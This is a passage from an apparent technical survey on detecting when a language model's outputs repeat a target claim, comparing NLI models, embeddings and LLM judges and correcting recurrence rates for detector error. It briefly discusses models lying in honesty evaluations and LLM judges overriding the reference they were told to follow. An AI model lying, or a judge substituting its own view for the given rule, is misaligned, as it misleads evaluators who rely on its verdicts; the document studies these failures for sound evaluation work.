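| Full sentence and bare reference answer | yes | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and copy with the key fact changed | no | – | 0.91 | 0.45 |

In one pair from the first row, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one says that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The short answer does not entail the date, so the pair should fail strict mutual entailment. But it matches under the same-answer rule, which Hoche and colleagues use throughout. Part of the low score therefore comes from the difference between the two matching rules.

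The rest looks like error. The NLI score is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions, so a model that always assigned 1 to the step from long to short and 0 to the reverse would score 0.5. The NLI model scored 0.29, so its probability in the easier direction averaged at most 0.58, even if its probability in the other direction was always 0.

The second row is a cleaner test, because a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" adds nothing to "Paris" once the question is known. The NLI model still averaged only 0.27. F is an example of this situation, which is common in safety evaluations because stored reference answers are often just a name or a date.

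The embedding score of 0.91 has the opposite problem, because it is high even though the answers differ on the key fact. An LLM had rewritten each correct answer to change that fact while keeping the style, for instance by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. Hoche and colleagues also found high similarity, at 0.87, when they compared the answering model's internal representations of right and wrong answers that ended in the same four words, though they found only 491 such pairs.

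The diagnostic does not show which detector is better overall, because it gives no NLI score for contradictory answers. A detector that rejected every pair would look as bad as the NLI model in the first two rows and perfect in the third. Average scores are also a poor guide to error rates, since a suitable cutoff could separate two groups of pairs even if both had high scores.

### Training a detector to compare answers

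The replacement turns each answer, together with its question, into a vector. To train it, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions, and an LLM judge marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Training then made the vectors of two right answers more similar to each other than to the wrong answer's vector, by a margin of at least 0.2. Because all three answers concern the same question, the model cannot separate them by topic.

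They put the replacement into several existing methods for estimating uncertainty, including semantic entropy, and tested it with six other models on six other datasets. It improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best version reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest method without it. Semantic entropy improved from 0.61 to 0.73. Comparing 20 answers took about 0.03 seconds, down from more than a second, because the model processes each answer once instead of processing every pair.

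Much of the gain seems to come from the choice of wrong answers used as negative examples. Training with answers to unrelated questions instead gave an AUROC of only 0.71. Removing the question from the input lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.759 to 0.742, perhaps because many answers restate enough of the question to make sense without it.

Every training comparison in this design includes at least one right answer, so the model isn't trained to tell two different wrong answers apart, which matters for counting false claims. The only evidence that it handles wrong answers is that it correctly rates two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France as nearly identical. An honesty evaluator whose target claim is false should first check that the model also distinguishes a sentence naming Madrid from one naming Rome.

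The scores in the table are another reason for caution. Semantic entropy needs a yes-or-no verdict, and Hoche and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.5. Contradictory answers average 0.45 and bare reference answers 0.57, so this cutoff may misclassify many pairs of both kinds. A cutoff of 0.7 gave better AUROC results in a related method, but it would probably reject many bare answers.

### Checking the groups against people

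McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings of answers with a person's. They used 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and 100 GPT-4o mini answers to each. The table shows how often each method agreed with the person on whether two answers belonged together. The embedding row shows the result from the best setting for each column.

| Method | Answers with several meanings | Answers with one meaning |
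|---|---|---|
| NLI model, both directions | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini, both directions | 84% | 80% |
| Embeddings | 82% | 80% |

Every pair in the last column is a true match, so agreement there equals sensitivity. The NLI model missed 11% of matches and GPT-4o mini missed 20%. The other column mixes matches and non-matches, and the three methods' agreement scores there are too close to rank them. That column was also scored on another measure, which rates how well two groupings correspond from 0 to 1. The NLI model scored lowest, at 0.64, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.71 for embeddings.

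These results suggest that mutual entailment works reasonably well for short factual answers. However, only one person made the reference groups, so there is no way to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the detector's errors.

Chejarla examined false matches directly. A small NLI model had merged 9,812 pairs of short answers to trivia and search questions, and one rater checked a random 200 of them. The rater found 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. Given the sample size, the true share of clear errors could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. Ten of the 16 errors were pairs of short names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", which are different fruits.

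An error rate of 8% among merged pairs means a precision of about 92%, or less if the debatable pairs count as errors. Sensitivity is unknown because the rater did not check the pairs the model kept apart. Switching from exact matching to this NLI model lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points on those questions for every method that relied on agreement between answers. Chejarla did not test how much of that drop came from the wrong merges, but expects a larger NLI model to avoid most of them.

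### Function calls and computer code

NLI models do much worse on text that differs from their training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested function calls, the structured commands that a language model sends to other software. Grouping calls by mutual entailment gave an AUROC of 0.60, while checking for identical text gave 0.75. The comparison used only one language model and one combined set of tasks.

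They suggest this happens because entailment is the wrong relation for such text. A command to divide 19 by 53 stays the same if its two labelled inputs are listed in the opposite order, but not if the numbers swap labels. A program that parses the command can reliably tell these cases apart. Grouping by structure gave an average AUROC of 0.74 across eight models, compared with 0.72 for exact matching.

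Bouchard and colleagues found a similar failure on 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL. The NLI model put nearly all the programs for a problem in one group, whether or not they did the same thing. Semantic entropy based on those groups was close to guessing, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.58 in all but one case. When an LLM instead judged whether two programs would produce the same outputs, the AUROC rose to between 0.83 and 0.86 on Python.

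Reducing each of the NLI model's results to a label discarded small differences in probability that were useful for ranking. The same model's average probability of no contradiction reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on Python and up to 0.79 on SQL.

NLI models can therefore err in either direction. They split correct answers of different lengths and merge programs that behave differently, so changing the cutoff would not fix both problems. An evaluator whose outputs include several kinds of text should check each kind separately.

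### Different claims that entail each other

Even a perfect test of mutual entailment can match unrelated claims. For example, the theorems "There are infinitely many prime numbers" and "The square root of 2 is irrational" are both true. In standard logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever Q is true, so each theorem implies the other.

"There are infinitely many primes" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" imply each other, because each can be proved without assuming the other. Two false mathematical statements also imply each other, because a false assumption implies anything.

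This is a practical problem for anyone who uses proofs to check whether two mathematical statements are equivalent. In *SemantEq* (2026), models proved both directions for about two in five non-equivalent pairs. More capable models could make the problem worse, since they can prove more conclusions without using the premise.

For everyday text, the Text Analysis Conference limits the use of background knowledge so that a claim doesn't count as entailed just because it is true. For example, "The Arden Bridge is green" does not entail "Paris is the capital of France", even though the second claim is well known. But a detector that has learned many facts may still mistake a true claim for an entailed one, especially when the claims are familiar.

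An evaluator can test whether the detector uses the premise by replacing it with an unrelated sentence. If the detector still returns "entailment", its verdict depends only on the hypothesis, and the original result is no evidence of a match. For mathematical proofs, the evaluator can check whether the proof still works without the assumption.

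## Comparing with a language model as judge

Unlike an NLI model, an LLM judge takes instructions, so an evaluator can give it the whole matching rule, including the parts about rust, hedges and attribution. The evaluator can also change the rule without training a new model. But the judge may not follow the rule, and its errors depend partly on what the evaluator asks it to decide.

### Four ways to use a judge

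In *pair matching*, the judge receives the target and an output and decides whether they make the same claim. This doesn't require a question or a list of answers, so it works on statements from any source. The judge's decisions depend heavily on how the prompt defines "the same claim".

*Reference grading* gives the judge a question, the model's output and a stored reference answer. The judge marks the output correct or incorrect, sometimes with partial credit. The question makes short replies such as F easy to interpret. The weakness is that a judge may take "correct" to mean "true" instead of "in agreement with the reference".

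*Answer mapping* gives the judge one statement at a time and a fixed list of possible answers. For the bridge, the list might be "corrosion", "flood", "collision", "another cause" and "no clear answer". A program then checks whether two statements received the same label. *MASK*, by Ren and colleagues, uses a version of this design. The judge never sees the two statements together, so similar wording cannot lead it to treat them as the same claim, and the groups of answers do not depend on the order of comparison. Sorting 200 outputs takes 200 calls, while comparing every pair takes 19,900. However, someone has to write the list in advance, and two quite different claims can both receive the label "another cause".

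*Fact grading* splits the target into separate facts, and the judge marks each one as absent, partial or full in the output. A program then applies the matching rule to these labels, so the evaluator can change the rule without running the judge again, as with Song and colleagues' six labels. The partial label is the least reliable. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) ran four graders twice on the same answers and found that verdicts such as "partial" and "cannot judge" were the least repeatable.

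### A sample prompt

A fact-grading prompt for the bridge claim could read:

> Read the output as an answer to the question. For each fact, reply "full" if the output asserts it, "partial" if the output gives it vaguely or only as someone else's view, and "absent" otherwise. Treat anything the output accepts from the question as asserted. Count rust as corrosion. Ignore whether the facts are true.
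>
> 1. The Arden Bridge closed.
> 2. The closure was in 2019.
> 3. Corrosion caused the closure.

The table shows the labels that a judge should give if it follows the prompt literally.

| Candidate | Closed | In 2019 | Corrosion | All three full? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reworded) | full | full | full | yes |
| B (no cause) | full | full | absent | no |
| C (2018) | full | absent | full | no |
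| D (denial) | absent | absent | absent | no |
| E ("some engineers say") | partial | partial | partial | no |
| F ("Rust") | full | full | full | yes |

A program that requires three "full" labels gives the same verdicts as the honesty rule. The looser unlearning rule accepts B and E but not C. It is harder to reproduce because B and C both get two "full" labels and one "absent", even though B leaves out a fact and C contradicts one. A fourth label, "contradicted", would distinguish them.

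That label would not help with D, which denies the combination of facts without denying any particular one. Fact-by-fact grading gives D the same result as an output about the weather. An evaluator who wants to count denials should therefore also ask the judge about the whole claim.

### Claim-matching experiments

Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga tested pair matching on 1,000 pairs, each a tweet and a claim that the website Snopes had checked. Half the pairs matched. Their prompts described the task as matching, paraphrase or inference, and each included ten solved examples. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the 13 prompts, with their wording shortened.

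| Question in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does A match B? | 76 | 72 | 91 | 78 |
| Do A and B refer to the same event? | 85 | 90 | 95 | 60 |
| Given A, is B guaranteed true? | 64 | 78 | 79 | 92 |
| Supposing A, can we infer B? | 76 | 93 | 88 | 53 |
| Taking A as truth, is B true or false? | 68 | 61 | 84 | 36 |

A cosine cutoff scored about 77, and a small classifier trained on 1,790 other pairs scored 96. Giving Gemini both the "same event" and "infer" instructions raised its score to 97.

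No wording was best for every model. Llama scored 92 when asked whether B was guaranteed and 53 when asked whether it could be inferred, although the two questions are nearly the same. The solved examples caused part of this gap, because Llama sometimes compared the test claims with the examples instead of with each other. Without the examples, its score on the "infer" prompt rose to 74.

A prompt written by a model can still work much better for one model than for another. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025), in *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs*, gave models example pairs with answers and asked them to write instructions for the task. With one prompt written by Llama, Mistral scored 97 but Llama itself scored only 77. With another prompt, which used the phrase "the same event, topic, or idea", the two models scored 95 and 94.

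The high scores are only weak evidence of how well the models handle hard pairs. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga created the non-matching pairs by combining each tweet with a claim that belonged to a different tweet, so the tweet and claim in most of these pairs are probably about different subjects. A detector could do very well on them and still accept C. The models are also old, and current ones should classify such pairs easily.

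Because the labels follow the same-fact-check rule, some verdicts recorded as errors would be correct in an honesty evaluation. Llama rejected a pair in which one claim gave a speed-camera limit of 70 mph and the other 72 mph. In the follow-up work, models rejected a pair because *Friends* was staying on Netflix in 2019 according to one claim and leaving according to the other.

A more serious problem was that the "true or false" prompts often led models to check whether the claims were true instead of comparing them. Llama's accuracy on the last prompt in the table was 50%, no better than chance. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga recommend leaving the words "true" and "false" out of such prompts.

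### Grading answers against a reference

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of LLM judges with people at grading answers against a reference. It tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers. Three annotators and every judge scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. Each judge graded every answer twice, the second time with the order of the answer and the reference swapped, and its score was the average of the two.

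Han and colleagues first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges reached it. A judge that always scored 0.3 points lower than people would still correlate perfectly with them, so the second test compared kappas. Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.80, and 27 judges came within one standard deviation of the human average or exceeded it. Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4.5 both reached 0.81, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.77.

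This is good evidence that many models can grade ordinary answers about as consistently as people do. The pass/fail boundary is rough because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators. The score also covers the whole answer, so the evaluator cannot tell from it whether the target claim recurred. An output that repeats the claim but leaves out other parts of the reference may get 0.5.

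Feng and colleagues report results for a 2026 judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They graded 998 short answers to trivia and search questions. People checked 400 of these and found 384 clearly right or wrong. The table shows the average credit that each method gave to wrong answers and withheld from right ones.

| Method | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
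| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Shared words | 7% | 67% |
| BEM, a model trained on equivalent answers | 40% | 15% |
| DeepSeek, correct or incorrect | 3% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, five-point scale | 7% | 16% |
| FactForm | 7% | 8% |

In FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own method, DeepSeek fills in a form with five fields: whether the answer makes a definite claim, how it relates to the reference, whether retrieved evidence supports it, whether DeepSeek's own knowledge supports it, and whether it contains a serious error. A program then calculates the score, mostly from these fields.

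The annotators judged whether each answer was true, not whether it matched the reference. Reference lists are often incomplete, and about 30% of the answers that the dataset had marked incorrect were true. When a plain judge rejects such an answer, the rejection counts as an error in the table, even though the answer does make a different claim from the reference. The 20% figure therefore probably overstates how many repeats the judge would miss.

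For the same reason, FactForm's advantage does not carry over to counting recurrences. Much of it comes from accepting true answers that the reference omits. On answers that the dataset marked correct, the plain judge had a lower average error than FactForm, 0.19 compared with 0.24. An evaluator could still use the fields for commitment and relation to the reference, and leave out the evidence and the judge's own knowledge.

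### When the judge knows the reference is false

An LLM judge may grade an answer by facts it has learned instead of by the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving 13 judges false references. They took about 3,450 questions from four datasets and paired each true reference with a false one. GPT-4o then wrote an answer to agree with each reference, which gave four combinations of reference and answer per question. A judge should accept an answer only when it agrees with the reference in the prompt, even if that reference is false.

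Lee and colleagues created incorrect reference answers in two main ways. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the dataset, for example changing the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, for example that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. They kept only the plausible answers that all 13 judges considered wrong. People also checked the swaps and the sentences.

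The table shows how often six of the judges accepted an answer that agreed with a false reference. Every such pair is a true match, so the figures are sensitivities in percent. NQ-Open contains general search questions and SciQ contains science questions.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8 | 71.2 | 14.0 | 60.5 |
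| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 80.7 | 32.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.6 | 96.0 | 14.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 98.2 | 99.3 | 94.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 |

When the NQ-Open references were true, GPT-4o accepted about 95% of matching answers. When they were replaced with false ones, it sometimes rejected answers that matched the false reference. For example, one question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was the actor Bing Russell. The tested answer also named Bing Russell, but GPT-4o graded it incorrect on the grounds that the reference was wrong, the answer repeated the mistake, and the right answer was Shere Khan.

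A judge can also make the opposite error and accept a true answer that contradicts the false reference. Qwen2.5 72B did this for 77% of the SciQ questions with random swaps. GPT-5 accepted the contradicting answer for 7% of the NQ-Open questions with random swaps, compared with 3% when the reference was true and the answer false.

Several results suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes the drop in accuracy. Accuracy hardly fell when the false reference was the judge's own answer to the question. It fell more for a famous swapped-in person than for an obscure one, and more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

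The oddness of the random swaps may also contribute, since a person who saw "126" as the number of campuses might suspect a typing error too. Most of the judges did much better on the plausible swaps, which are a better guide for safety evaluations because false claims there are usually believable.

Instructions help only partly. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, the drop in accuracy caused by false references on NQ-Open shrank from 37 to 23 percentage points for random swaps, but only from 13 to 11 for plausible ones. Adding worked examples with swapped references made results for plausible swaps slightly worse.

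### Whether stronger models do this more

Larger models did not reliably follow the reference better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, accuracy fell by 24 points for Qwen3 4B and by 29 for the 30B version, but the reasoning versions of the same two models lost only 15 and 7 points. GPT-5 lost 0 to 3 points across all datasets and both kinds of swap, which contradicts the paper's statement that all the judges show substantial drops.

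Asking an older model to reason works less reliably. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, the drop for plausible swaps on the PopQA dataset shrank from 11 points to 2. For random swaps on SciQ, the drop grew from 49 points to 66, because reasoning let the model recall the true answer and argue for it.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, suspect that stronger models could be worse judges in this respect. They had GPT-4o and human annotators decide whether 50 answers agreed with reference answers. The average kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person, and 0.90 between people. One question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being judged also said yes, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because it recommended sandpaper and motor oil.

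Their evidence about stronger models is indirect, since they did not test one as a judge. They point out that when GPT-5.2 was asked to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89% to 34% if a plausible passage contradicted that knowledge. But there GPT-5.2 relied too much on the passage, which is the opposite of overriding a reference. Another of their results fits the worry better. When told to answer only from a passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its knowledge, the largest gap of the six models.

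The direct evidence favors recent reasoning models, although none of these tests covers the newest ones. The 2026 judges that Feng and colleagues tested may still have the problem to some degree. Judges that saw only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 to 26 answers that were true but marked as not matching the references. Strict matching would give 0. Mistakes in the dataset's labels could also explain these scores.

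### When the target claim is itself false

An honesty evaluation often checks whether the tested model makes a statement it has learned is false. The judge has probably learned the same, and if it relies on that knowledge instead of the target statement, it will miss some of the lies.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 outputs repeat a false target and the other 700 give the true answer. With GPT-4o's error rates for plausible swaps on NQ-Open, the judge finds 214 of the repeats and wrongly counts 24 true answers as repeats, so the measured rate is 24% instead of 30%. The measured rate is 14% with GPT-4o's error rates for random swaps, and 32% with GPT-5's error rates for plausible swaps.

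The size of the error also depends on the subject. Judges override the reference most often on stable, well-known facts, so they are most likely to miss lies about those facts. A model that lies about basic science could look more honest than one that lies equally often about recent events.

The bridge example cannot reveal this failure, because the bridge is invented and no judge was trained on facts about it. An evaluator should test the judge on real facts, with a true target in half the pairs and a false target in the other half, and compare its sensitivity and specificity between the halves. Answer mapping may reduce the problem, since the judge is given no reference to reject. The judge could still misread an output that makes an absurd claim, and there seems to be no direct test of this.

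### Rewording the prompt

Some changes to the wording of a judge's instructions give it a different matching rule, such as replacing "paraphrases" with "semantically equivalent", but others should make no difference. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items using pairs of instructions meant to request the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

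A judge may also change its verdict when given the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ran each instruction twice and compared agreement between identical runs with agreement between the two wordings. Agreement between wordings was lower by an average of 6 percentage points for judging whether a statement was factual, 5 for choosing the better of two responses, 3 for choosing the more relevant passage, and 18 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

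The yes-or-no question about facts is the task most similar to claim matching. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 2 points on it, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 3 and the much older Llama 3 8B lost 11. The coherence result is a reason to avoid rating scales, but coherence remained the least stable task even when the five ratings were reduced to two, so part of the instability comes from how vague the question is.

Rewording the judge's prompt can change its verdicts without changing the recurrence rate, for example if ten matches become non-matches and ten non-matches become matches. An evaluator can run two or three versions of the prompt on the labelled pairs and report the range of recurrence rates.

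### Replacing the judge

Developers withdraw and update models, so a later evaluation may have to use a different judge. Feng and colleagues graded the same answers with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Terra. When the models used a five-point scale, their scores differed by an average of 0.02 on a range from 0 to 1, about as much as the scores from two runs of DeepSeek. With FactForm, the scores differed by 0.03, and 4.4% of the answers accounted for 93% of that difference. In a form with several steps, one different choice can change the score a lot.

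GPT-6.1 Terra also declined to score between 8% and 13% of answers with the ordinary judge prompts, but only 0.1% with FactForm. Leaving those answers out could change a recurrence rate more than the differences in scores would, especially if most of them are ambiguous.

Rankings from other tasks are a poor guide to choosing a replacement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where people compare the quality of chatbot answers, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench. Running an annotator-replacement test on the evaluator's own pairs is safer than relying on either ranking.

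The same study found a gap of 33 to 41 percentage points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, and chance agreement probably accounts for less than half of it. The raw figure leaves out every item that people labelled a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is about one third, as the paper states, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65% on all items, compared with 85% when ties are excluded. Correcting for chance would then explain about 17 points of the 37-point gap, and excluding ties would explain the other 20. The 71% chance agreement calculated earlier is correct only if both figures cover the same items.

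Repeatable verdicts don't prove that a judge is good either. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.99 on MT-Bench, but it favored one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair of answers appeared in both orders. An evaluator can check for a similar bias in pair matching by swapping the target and the output. If the matching rule requires entailment in only one direction, the prompt has to keep that direction the same after the swap.

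### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote of several judges reduces the errors that they make independently. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. But if all three are wrong together on 6% of pairs and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong on about 6.5%, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below 6%.

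Models share many errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and altered versions of each. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Differences in question difficulty would produce part of this overlap, but a panel still fails on questions that all its models get wrong, whatever the reason.

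A single model can also agree with itself and be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60% of the cases where a model was wrong, its answers were highly consistent across versions of the question. Consistent answers were still wrong less often than inconsistent ones, at about 6% compared with about 34%. The study tested models that answered questions, not judges that compared statements, so the exact figures may not apply to claim matching.

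Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine leading judges from seven model families provide only about as much information as two independent votes. Agreement among nine such judges is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent people would be.

Voting does little to stop judges from overriding the reference. Lee and colleagues took a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts from GPT-4o. For random swaps on NQ-Open, accuracy fell by 43 points with voting and 40 with a single reasoned verdict. For plausible swaps, it fell by 7 points with voting and 8 with a single verdict. A panel of different judges could also fail. On SciQ with random swaps, ten of the 13 judges rejected more than half of the true matches, so a majority vote would probably have overruled the three that followed the reference.

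Panels are more useful for finding pairs that people should check. A pair is uncertain when judges from different developers disagree about it, just as it is when two prompts produce conflicting verdicts. The evaluator should also have people label a random sample of the pairs on which all the judges agree, including some with false targets, because a mistake that every judge makes produces no disagreement.

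## Turning verdicts on pairs into a recurrence rate

The share of outputs that a detector marks "same claim" is only a *raw rate*, because it includes the detector's errors. In the earlier example, the base rate was 5% but the raw rate was 14%, and the distortion is worse for rarer claims.

Suppose a model repeats the target claim in 200 of 10,000 outputs, a true rate of 2%. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds 180 of the 200 repeats. It also wrongly accepts 5% of the other 9,800 outputs, which adds 490 false matches. The raw rate is 670 in 10,000, or 6.7%, and only 27% of the matches are real.

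### Bias in the raw rate

Write *r* for the true rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity. The expected raw rate *p* is the share of true matches plus the share of false ones:

*p* = *s* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to the same detector at several true rates.

| True rate | Raw rate | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
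| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 90% |
| 80% | 73.0% | 99% |

For some detectors, false matches and missed matches cancel out when a third of the outputs repeat the claim. The raw rate is too high below that point and too low above it. The point varies by detector. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, where the raw rate is too high until the true rate reaches 75%.

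The raw rate also understates differences between models. A second model that repeats the claim in 4% of its outputs, twice as often as the first, would have a raw rate of 8.4%, which is only a quarter higher than the first model's.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this bias in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

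1. Multiply out the last term: *p* = *sr* + (1 − *c*) − (1 − *c*)*r*.
2. Collect the terms with *r*: *p* = (*s* + *c* − 1)*r* + (1 − *c*).
3. Subtract 1 − *c* and divide: *r* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which is the true rate.

The denominator is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. As J approaches 0, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average J of 0.41 for judging which of two chatbot answers people prefer, but only 0.05 for judging whether code is correct, which is too low for a useful correction.

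When the claim is rare, the correction needs a very accurate estimate of specificity. If the evaluator estimates specificity at 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 3.1%. An estimate of 94% gives 0.8%, and 93% gives a negative rate. Sensitivity matters much less, since an estimate of 80% instead of 90% only raises the corrected rate to 2.3%.

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether the true rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation to convert the limit into a raw rate. For this detector, a limit of 5% becomes a raw rate of 9.25%. A model with a true rate of 2% has a raw rate of 6.7%, so it passes the converted limit but would wrongly fail if its raw rate were compared directly with 5%.

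### False matches over many outputs

Some tests measure whether a model repeats the claim at least once in several attempts. If the model never repeats it, a detector with 95% specificity still has a 40% chance of reporting at least one false match in ten outputs, because the probability of correctly rejecting all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. With 100 outputs, the chance of a false match rises to 99%. A specificity of 99.9% would lower these chances to 1% for ten outputs and 10% for 100.

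These figures assume that errors are independent. However, ten answers to the same prompt often have similar wording, so a detector that misclassifies one will probably misclassify others. As a result, tests with no false matches and tests with several are both more likely than calculated. A person should read the flagged outputs before the evaluator reports that the model repeated the claim, especially in unlearning evaluations that sample the same question many times.

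### Searching among many pairs

An evaluator who isn't checking for one particular claim may compare every output with every other. With 1,415 outputs, that makes about a million pairs. Suppose 500 of those pairs match, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It finds 450 of the matches and wrongly flags about 1,000 other pairs, so its precision is 31%.

A precision of 90% would require a specificity of about 99.995%, which is almost impossible to confirm by hand. If there are no false matches among *n* labelled non-matches, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. To confirm this specificity, the evaluator would therefore need about 60,000 labelled non-matches with no false matches among them.

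Larger searches are harder still. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) discusses a classifier that searches 100 billion web documents for the 10,000 written in a rare language. It finds 9,900 of them, but a false-positive rate of 0.01% adds 10 million other documents, so only about one result in a thousand is in that language.

A filter that takes little compute can remove most pairs before the main detector runs. For example, it could discard every pair whose embedding similarity is below a low cutoff. Suppose this keeps 95% of the matches and 1% of the non-matches, leaving 475 matches and about 10,000 non-matches. If the main detector's error rates stay the same on the remaining pairs, it finds about 428 of the matches and wrongly flags about ten non-matches, for a precision of 98%.

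The error rates will probably change, because the filter keeps the pairs that look most alike, and these are often the ones the main detector gets wrong. In the worst case, all 1,000 original false matches pass the filter. Precision then stays at about 30%, and the filter only reduces computation. The evaluator should therefore measure specificity on pairs that have passed the filter.

Filtering also limits overall sensitivity to 95%, because the 25 matches that the filter discarded never reach the main detector. Here, overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A filter that requires shared words would discard F from the bridge example, and even a perfect judge could not recover it. Checking a random sample of discarded pairs is unlikely to reveal the loss, because the 25 matches are scattered among nearly 990,000 pairs. It is more practical to run a set of known matches through the filter,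 including some with few words in common, and count how many pass.

### A confidence interval for the corrected rate

If the evaluator treats the detector's verdicts as correct, the 95% confidence interval in the first example runs from 6.2% to 7.2%. It is narrow because there are 10,000 outputs, but it excludes the true rate of 2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues use an interval that also covers the uncertainty in the detector's error rates. The evaluator estimates those rates from hand-labelled pairs, of which *m*₁ are matches and *m*₀ are non-matches. If *n* is the number of outputs the detector judged, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

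[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *r*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the sample of outputs, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate.

If people label 400 random outputs in the example, they should find about 392 non-matches and eight matches. The interval is then 2% plus or minus 2.6 percentage points, or 0% to 4.6% after cutting it off at zero. Uncertainty in the specificity estimate accounts for about 92% of the variance. Running the detector on a million outputs instead of 10,000 would narrow the interval only to plus or minus 2.5 points.

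Lee, Zeng and colleagues also adjust for small samples by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group. If the detector finds all eight labelled matches, the adjusted sensitivity is 9/10 instead of 8/8. In their simulations with 1,000 outputs and 200 labels, the full interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw rate almost always missed it.

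### Dividing the labels between matches and non-matches

The variance formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a shortcut:

*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *c*)/(1 − *s*)]

In the example, the shortcut gives about ten non-matches per match. It assumes that the detector is nearly perfect, so that the raw rate is close to the true rate, but here the raw rate is more than three times the true rate. Minimizing the variance directly gives the best division, about 36 non-matches per match. A random sample has 49 per match and gives practically the same interval, while an equal split widens the interval to plus or minus 3.5 points. If half the outputs repeated the claim, the best division would be about three non-matches for every four matches.

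Evaluators don't know the true labels before people label the outputs, but they can choose which outputs to label by the detector's verdict. This distorts the estimated error rates. Suppose people label 200 outputs that the detector accepted and 200 that it rejected. They would find about 54 matches and 146 non-matches in the first group, and almost no matches in the second. Calculated directly from these counts, sensitivity would be 99% and specificity 58%.

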